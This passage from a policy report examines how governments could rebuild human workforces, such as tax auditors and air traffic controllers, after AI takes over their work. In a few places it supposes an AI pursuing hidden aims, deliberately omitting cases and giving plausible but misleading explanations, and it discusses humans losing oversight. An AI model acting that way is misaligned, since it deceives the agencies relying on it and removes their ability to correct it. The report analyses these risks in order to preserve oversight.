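In *DARPA Digital Tutor*, Matuschak complains that the published descriptions of the tutor are too thin for other designers to build on. He traces the work to Acuitus, a California company that had received more than $50 million from US government agencies and went on to sell its own IT training.

Today's AI should make a tutor much cheaper to build, because it can hold an open-ended conversation without programmers writing rules for each topic. An agency would still need to find its best people and record how they teach before they leave.

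### Better work with AI, or better workers?

Trials of newer AI have measured both how well people work with the AI and how well they work without it. An agency that only wants to restore its output may just need staff who work well with the AI, but one rebuilding a workforce that could take over if the AI failed needs staff who can work well without it.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Greg Kestin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Harvard in which 194 physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class. The students learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson, typically in less time. The instructors had designed the tutor carefully, giving it worked solutions and telling it to go one step at a time. The tests came straight after each lesson, so they didn't measure how much the students remembered a year later.

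Design mattered even more in a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary chatbot for math practice and others a version that offered hints written with teachers. Practice scores rose 48 percent with the chatbot and 127 percent with the hints. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used neither tool. Students who had used the hints scored about the same as those who had used neither, so even the better tool had not produced lasting gains.

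Adults can have the same difficulty. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without it. Developers who used the AI to ask about concepts learned more than those who had it write the code.

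The most encouraging workplace evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 agents at a software company as it gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30 percent more. Agents with two months' experience and the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. When the system went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it, which suggests they had learned from it.

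Support agents see dozens of problems a day and quickly find out whether a reply worked, so they could check the AI's suggestions against results. A new revenue agent may wait two years to close an audit and could not check suggestions in the same way.

Experienced workers may also lose skill when they use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI to highlight such growths. Afterward, the rate in colonoscopies done without the AI fell to 22.4 percent. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the drop.

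The AI in most of these studies was much weaker than what agencies can buy now. Better AI would improve the work people do with it, but it might also give them less reason to think for themselves. Parker made a similar point about the self-diagnosing machines of the 1980s, which gave technicians false confidence and kept them from developing the skill they needed when the machine was wrong. An agency that trains people with AI should therefore test them without it and count only those who pass as fully proficient.

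### Simulators for air traffic controllers

The FAA says its tower simulators speed up training by 27 percent, a figure the National Academies repeat as "reported." It is unclear how the FAA measured this, or whether it applies to all of training or only part. If it applied to all training at a small tower, which takes 1.6 to 1.9 years, the simulator would save five to six months.

Tower simulators don't help trainees at en route centers, where training takes longest. Those centers have their own classroom and simulator lessons, but training there still took longer in the 2010s than it had before.

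The FAA is buying many more tower simulators anyway. In 2023 it promised to install them at 95 facilities by the end of 2025, and Congress then told it to extend them to nearly all towers. In its 2026 plan, the FAA raises the number to 117 facilities and says this will reduce certification times, but doesn't give a measured reduction. It could measure this fairly easily by comparing certification times at towers that got a simulator early with times at similar towers that got one late.

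Colleges are also using simulators to replace the FAA's academy. In September 2026 Shenandoah University in Virginia became the 13th college program whose graduates can go straight to a facility, according to Halldale Group's *New Certificate Lets Students Skip FAA Academy*. Its simulator recognizes speech and replies, so students can practice radio calls and emergencies with software playing the pilot.

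The college course takes two years, much longer than the academy's, but it shortens the FAA's part of the training because the agency doesn't have to provide an academy place or instructor. The effect is small so far. When there were five such programs, the FAA expected to hire about 25 of their graduates a year. At the same rate, 13 programs would supply about 65, or 3 percent of the trainees it hired in fiscal 2026.

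### What would get shorter?

Suppose a recruit takes five years to go from application to full proficiency, about as long as a controller at an en route center takes. The table shows a plausible breakdown of those years, then halves the time for the two stages that software can teach.

| Stage | Now | With a tutor and simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, with medical and security checks | 9 months | 9 months |
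| Classroom lessons | 6 months | 3 months |
| Simulator exercises and practice cases | 12 months | 6 months |
| Supervised live work | 27 months | 27 months |
| Waiting for cases, trainers or a final assessment | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 60 months | 51 months |

A reasonable guess is that software could halve the time needed for the stages it can teach, since training with the Navy's tutor took 16 weeks and the classroom course took 35. But that would shorten the total time by only 15 percent.

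An AI tutor could give a new revenue agent dozens of old cases to work through during a two-year audit, although it can't make the audit finish sooner or speed up a background check. This might be its most valuable use in tax work, because an agent sees only a few large cases in the first years. The agency would need to have kept good records of those cases, including what the auditors missed.

Live work is hard to replace partly because someone has to take responsibility for it. When a trainee controller does it, the certified colleague supervising them is responsible. Even if an AI could supervise just as well, the law or the agency's rules would have to allow it, and someone would still have to sign the certificate.

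Simulators can shorten live work by preparing people better for it, especially for emergencies. If better practice cut the 27 months by a quarter, the five-year path would take about 44 months. Sherlock's results suggest that such a cut is possible for fault-finding, but for controllers only the FAA's own figure supports it.

### Saving the trainers' time

The effect on a whole workforce depends on whose time the software saves. The earlier estimate of 16 years to rebuild US air traffic control after 1981 assumed three years of training and one trainee for every two experienced workers. If software cut training time by 15 percent, with all the savings in the classroom, the estimate would still be about 16 years. Each recruit would finish sooner, but experienced workers could still train only the same number of people on live traffic each year.

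If the software instead cut by a quarter the time each recruit needs with an experienced worker, the same workers could train a third more people. The estimate would then fall from 16 years to about 11. So an agency short of trainers should first look for lessons and exercises that software could take over from its experienced workers.

At the FAA, both kinds of saving would help, because the academy is short of instructors too. An AI tutor that let each instructor handle twice as many students could ease that shortage, but more graduates would then need live trainers. In the classroom, Navy students who had used the Digital Tutor for four weeks outscored the Navy's own instructors on a written test, 126 points to 96. But Fletcher and Morrison thought the instructors were still essential for keeping order, helping when the software got stuck, and teaching recruits how the Navy works.

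An agency with no experienced workers would gain the most from AI tutors and simulators, because they might replace some of the outside teachers it needs, at least for teaching explicit knowledge and providing practice problems.

### Could an AI pass on what it knows?

An AI that has done a job for years might have the tacit knowledge that experienced staff once had. If it could teach that knowledge, an agency could lose its last human expert without losing the skill. This assumes the agency still trusts the AI to teach.

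The two military tutors show that software can store and teach some tacit knowledge. Sherlock's designers studied hundreds of technicians to find out how experts decide what to check next, which the experts had trouble explaining. The designers built those decisions into the tutor, and beginners learned them. The Digital Tutor's students did about as well on the same written test as sailors the human experts had taught directly. In customer support, the AI learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, and newcomers picked up some of the best agents' methods without anyone writing them down.

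In all three cases, though, the knowledge came from people the designers could watch or record. A better test is whether an AI can teach people something no person already knows. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They extracted ideas from the program that didn't appear in human games and turned them into puzzles. Four grandmasters solved more of these puzzles after studying the program's moves. But they were among the world's best players, and beginners might have learned nothing from the same moves.

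Asking an AI to explain its methods is less reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

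The model's answer would still teach someone to add. An explanation can help a student even if it doesn't describe what the AI does, as long as the method works for people. A mismatch is more dangerous in a job like auditing, where no textbook method exists. An AI might pick out suspicious tax returns from patterns across millions of them, but give sensible-sounding reasons that would lead a human auditor to the wrong returns.

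AI tutors are also limited in teaching physical skills. Navy instructors, rather than the Digital Tutor, taught the hands-on hardware work. An AI that only reads and writes could explain how to weld but couldn't show an apprentice how it should feel.

While an agency still has experienced staff, it can test how much its AI can teach. It could have the AI train one group of recruits and its own experts train another, then give both groups the same unfamiliar cases to handle without AI. If the AI-trained recruits do as well, the agency has a second way to teach that part of the job. If they do worse, their mistakes should show which knowledge only the staff have.

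## What if AI runs the work and no human workforce remains?

If people had to take tax auditing back from AI two years after they stopped doing it, former auditors could restart the most important audits within about a year. Rebuilding the full workforce would take ten years or more. After 30 years, there would be no former auditors to recall, and even a small human service would take 16 to 29 years to build. These estimates come from a worked example that relies on several guesses, because no government has yet had to do this.

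### How far agencies have gone

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost staff before its managers looked to AI. In January 2026 it had 28 percent fewer employees than a year earlier, even after about 2,000 new hires, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Hill (2025), the acting inspector general, wrote in *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* that Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for such cuts. Hill warned that the IRS still needed experienced people to interpret new tax laws and stop fraudulent refunds. The office that stops those refunds had lost 18 percent of its staff, and Hill estimated that it might miss nearly $360 million in fraudulent refunds in the next filing season.

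In late 2025 the IRS began using AI agents to search and summarize case files in its legal, appeals and taxpayer advocate offices, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). An executive at Salesforce, which sells the agents, said they could not make final decisions or pay out money. An IRS lawyer told Axios that the layoffs probably had causes other than AI.

The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), up from 10 on its first list in 2022, though that list had missed many. By September 2026 it had hundreds and had not assessed the risks of some, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). When the IRS uses AI to find suspicious returns, the software usually gives each return a risk score and an official decides whether to audit. One official told GAO that the IRS might never use one of these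 models because too few auditors might be left to act on its results.

Agencies have gone further in automating telephone service. Taxpayers had nearly 25 million sessions with IRS chatbots and voice bots in the 2025 filing season, up from over 5 million the year before. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, cut 8,000 jobs between January 2025 and June 2026, half of them in roles that deal with the public (Bramwell, *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025* (2026)). Yet the agency says its average telephone wait fell from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, with automated systems handling 40 percent of calls (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026)). That is a large improvement if the figures are right, but they don't show how often callers got correct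 answers.

Will reported that the Agriculture Department official who called human checking "untenable" wants AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us," though the tools would have minimal access to the department's systems. Staff who only read an AI's reports would get little practice at the work. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep people involved.

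The IRS might also struggle to identify which work it would have to take back from AI. GAO found that the agency's list of AI uses left out several tools for building criminal cases. The team that keeps that list and oversees the agency's AI had lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

### One function after 2, 10 and 30 years

Imagine a tax agency with 10,000 fully proficient auditors who examine business and partnership returns. AI takes over their work, and they all leave on the same day. Later the agency discovers that the AI has been ignoring one kind of tax evasion, or choosing audits to serve an aim nobody gave it. The agency now wants people to do the work again.

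Suppose the auditors were evenly spread in age from 30 to 60, and the agency won't rehire anyone over 60. If it recalls them after two years, 31 percent of those young enough would return, and 88 percent of those who return would requalify. After ten years, those shares fall to 18 percent and 65 percent. They are in line with the earlier estimates for recall. The rebuilding times use the earlier growth formula, with three years of training, 5 percent attrition and a 70 percent pass rate. The shorter time in each range assumes one trainee for each experienced auditor, and the longer assumes one for every two.

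| | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former auditors who requalify | About 2,500 | About 780 | None |
| Time to retrain them | 6 months | 18 months | Not applicable |
| Who can teach | Returning auditors | Returning auditors, with retired ones in the classroom | Nobody with recent practice |
| Courses | Slightly out of date | Closed, but the materials survive | Need rewriting |
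| Applicants | Plenty of accountants | Fewer, if private firms have automated too | Possibly none with related experience |
| Years until 2,000 auditors are working | About 1 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 29 |
| Years until 10,000 are working | 10 to 23 | 19 to 42 | 27 to 55 |

After two years, the agency's main task is to find its former staff and persuade them to come back. Many could still have long careers ahead of them. Bloomberg Government reported that about 45 percent of those who left the IRS had between one and 11 years' experience.

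After ten years, two-thirds of the former auditors would still be under 60, but most would have settled into other work. The 780 who requalified could handle some of the largest cases while they trained others. Universities might have cut their accounting courses if private firms no longer hired many graduates, much as they closed nuclear engineering departments when reactor orders stopped.

After 30 years, even the youngest former auditor would be 60. Some could describe the job to a class, but the first new auditors would have to learn most of it by trial and error. Under the table's assumptions, 1,000 recruits spend a year preparing and then six years on three rounds of two-year audits, and half become proficient. The agency would then have a core of 500 after seven years.

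If this first group had 2,000 people who taught themselves successfully, the full workforce would take 18 to 33 years to rebuild instead of 27 to 55. Because the group would learn without trainers, the agency could start with as many recruits as it could afford, but it would have to accept thousands of poor audits while they learned. An air traffic agency could not let beginners learn this way on real flights.

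### What the historical cases don't cover

In every earlier case, someone elsewhere still knew how to do the work. Congo borrowed air traffic controllers, Cambodia learned psychiatry from Norwegians, and Britain bought help from an American submarine yard. If every country automated the same job at about the same time, there would be nobody to borrow. A few countries would probably automate late, and their tax auditors, for example, could teach general methods even where tax laws differ. But these countries could spare only a few people, and several governments might want them at once.

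The work may also have changed so much that no human version of it exists. Today's air traffic rules divide the sky into blocks that a controller can watch. An AI might guide thousands of flights together without the blocks, so people taking over would first have to redesign the airspace. But automation can also make work easier for people to understand. The IRS is developing AI tools to translate its old computer code, including a major system written in a 60-year-old language, into modern languages that more programmers know.

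Volume is a harder problem. If people had to handle 25 million chatbot sessions in one filing season, at ten minutes each, the IRS would need more than 10,000 staff answering questions for 400 hours each. This overstates the need, because many people who try a chatbot would never have called. The number of audits could grow much more. In 2022 the IRS could start about 7,500 complex audits a year out of more than 4 million returns. If an AI audited all 4 million, a human workforce of the old size could audit only about one in 500 of them. The government would then have to simplify the tax rules or accept more evasion, however much it spent on training.

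### Can the AI that failed teach its successors?

The AI might be the only teacher available, and it would have written all the agency's records for many years. How far people could trust it would depend on what went wrong. A system that can't handle a new tax law may still teach the old law well. But a system pursuing its own aims could deliberately leave out cases to serve those aims, and its explanations might still sound sensible.

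Trainees could safely learn from the AI anything they could check elsewhere, such as the text of the law or how to read a company's accounts. They should be more careful about letting it choose their practice cases. If the AI had ignored one kind of tax evasion for ten years, its files would contain few examples, and trainees would conclude that this kind of evasion was rare.

The agency would need evidence from outside the system. Audits that people completed before the handover would help, but they would become less relevant as the law and evasion methods changed. Bank records, court judgments and full audits of randomly chosen taxpayers would give more recent evidence. IRS officials have told GAO that fewer audits by their staff would mean less data on audit outcomes for training AI. That shortage would also make it harder for people to find the AI's mistakes.

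This problem is smaller in jobs with quick feedback. A trainee controller can test the AI's advice in a simulator and see at once whether the aircraft stay apart, whereas a trainee auditor may never find out about income that both they and the AI missed.

### Does losing the skill mean losing control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and officials. As AI replaces them, institutions depend on people less, and formal controls such as voting may weaken too. Each step can look sensible because keeping people in the work often costs an organization more than using AI.

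The paper is mainly about influence, but lost skill would make the problem worse. Officials who understand a task can notice when it is going wrong, refuse an improper order, or tell the public. They also make it possible to take work back from AI. If voters elected a government that promised to return tax auditing to humans 30 years after AI took it over, most of that government's members would have left office before a full human workforce existed.

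People already control work they can't do themselves, but they rely on experts to tell them when something is wrong. Ministers, for example, oversee air traffic control without being able to direct an aircraft. Britain's defense ministry kept too few people at the yard building its Astute submarines to see how late the program was running. This suggests that a government needs some experts of its own, though far fewer than it would need to do all the work.

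Judging whether an AI was right not to audit a partnership takes much the same skill as auditing it. This makes auditing different from doing long calculations by hand, one of many skills people have safely given up, because a computer's arithmetic is easy to check.

A government could also notice the danger and stop before the last experts leave. The IRS invited some people back within a year. But it has focused its rehiring on telephone staff, whose absence the public notices quickly, while a shortage of auditors can stay hidden for years. The argument is therefore most convincing for work whose results are slow to appear and hard for outsiders to judge.

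### Why not switch to another AI?

The most serious objection to keeping or rebuilding a human workforce is that an agency whose AI fails could install a different one. For many failures, this is probably right. If a supplier went bankrupt or an update went wrong, a second system could take over long before the agency had trained new staff.

Switching helps less when both systems have the same fault. A new AI that learned from the old one's case files might learn to ignore the same kind of evasion. If managers got bad results by telling the first system to collect as much money as possible per audit, they would probably get bad results again by giving the second system the same instruction.

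Systems from different companies can also make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 AI models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Some of those matches would happen by chance, and answering test questions is different from doing an audit, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two AIs as proof.

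Someone also has to decide whether the new system is better than the old one. If a third AI compared them, someone would still have to decide whether to trust it. Without skilled people, the agency could still track results such as crashes, successful appeals or tax receipts. These measures work well for air traffic control but badly for tax collection, where receipts can reach a record high while auditing collapses.

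Skilled auditors could settle the question by checking a sample. To distinguish a system that gets 5 percent of cases wrong from one that gets 10 percent wrong, they would need about 430 cases for each system by the usual statistical standards. If people started those audits only after the AI failed, the answer would take about two years, the assumed length of a medium-complexity audit. If people had been completing 430 audits a year, the agency could test a new AI on the finished cases within days. The agency would have to keep those cases secret from the companies competing to supply the AI.

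If each auditor did five audits a year, this would take about 90 auditors. Other AI systems could therefore greatly reduce the number of people an agency needs, but the agency would still need enough people to judge those systems.

### What could fill the gap?

Even a fast rebuilding takes years, so an agency would need something to rely on in the meantime.

| Stopgap | How soon it could start | Main weakness |
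|---|---|---|
| Reduced service | Days | Some work doesn't get done, and what remains still needs people or a trusted AI |
| An older version of the same AI | Hours or days, if the agency kept a working copy | It may have the same fault and doesn't know recent rules |
| A different AI | Days if already tested and under contract, otherwise months | It may share the fault, and somebody has to judge it |
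| Recall after 2 years | 6 months or more | It brings back only about a quarter of the workforce |
| Recall after 10 years | 18 months or more | It brings back less than a tenth |

The FAA cut scheduled flights within a week in 1981, but it still had thousands of controllers and supervisors to direct the remaining flights. An aviation agency with no human staff might have to close the airspace if it switched off its AI. The tax agency could stop opening audits for a year or two without an immediate crisis. One IRS division stopped opening them for several months in 2025.

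Contracts may delay a switch more than technology does. About 80 percent of the IRS's AI uses in June 2025 involved outside contracts. But its purchasing office had just lost over 40 percent of its staff, and officials warned GAO of significant delays to new contracts. Treasury also required approval at the Secretary's level for each new contract. To be able to switch within days, an agency would have to sign a contract with a second supplier in advance and regularly test that supplier's system. It should also keep a working copy of an older system, since a company that only rents out its AI may withdraw old versions.

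The order in which an agency uses these stopgaps matters. It could reduce its service immediately, run an older or different AI on the simplest cases, and give returning staff the cases where an error would do the most harm.

### How large a core would be enough?

Instead of starting from nothing, an agency could keep some people doing the work after AI takes over the rest. The growth formula, turned around, gives the number it would need:

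core = target ÷ g^(years ÷ T)

Here g is the growth in each training period, T is the length of that period, and "years" is the longest delay the agency will accept. The table uses the same assumptions as the three-date example.

| Longest acceptable delay | Core needed to reach 2,000 auditors | Core needed to reach 10,000 auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 960 to 1,460 | 4,800 to 7,300 |
| 10 years | 460 to 1,070 | 2,300 to 5,300 |
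| 15 years | 220 to 780 | 1,100 to 3,900 |

Restoring the whole workforce within five years would require keeping a core of about half of it or more, which would remove much of the saving from AI. It is more realistic to choose the work that people must be able to take back, and accept that the rest will be left to AI or not done at all. Even then, the 90 auditors who could judge a replacement would be too few to rebuild a service of 2,000 within 15 years.

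The core would have to do real audits from start to finish, without AI choosing the cases or suggesting the findings. These auditors would have enough real work to keep their skills, which Britain's submarine designers would have had trouble finding. The agency could give them some of the hardest cases and a random sample of returns, which would also show what the AI was missing. An audit also depends on managers, lawyers and specialists, so the core would need some who worked without the AI too.

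It would also have to keep hiring. If a core of 460 auditors lost 5 percent a year, it would need about 33 recruits a year to replace the 23 who left, because some recruits would fail. Steady hiring would keep training courses open and give experienced auditors practice at teaching. If each auditor cost $200,000 a year, the core would cost $92 million a year, partly offset by the tax they collected.

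Air traffic control would need a different plan, because each controller certifies for a single facility's airspace. A few hundred controllers spread across the country could not take over a busy center. The agency would do better to keep complete human teams at selected facilities that direct live traffic every day, and decide in advance which routes those facilities could keep open.

A core like this would be an easy target for budget cuts, because the AI would appear to do the same work for less money. A five-year hiring freeze would cut the core from 460 auditors to about 356. Rebuilding to 2,000 would then take nearly 12 years instead of 10, even with one trainee for each experienced auditor.
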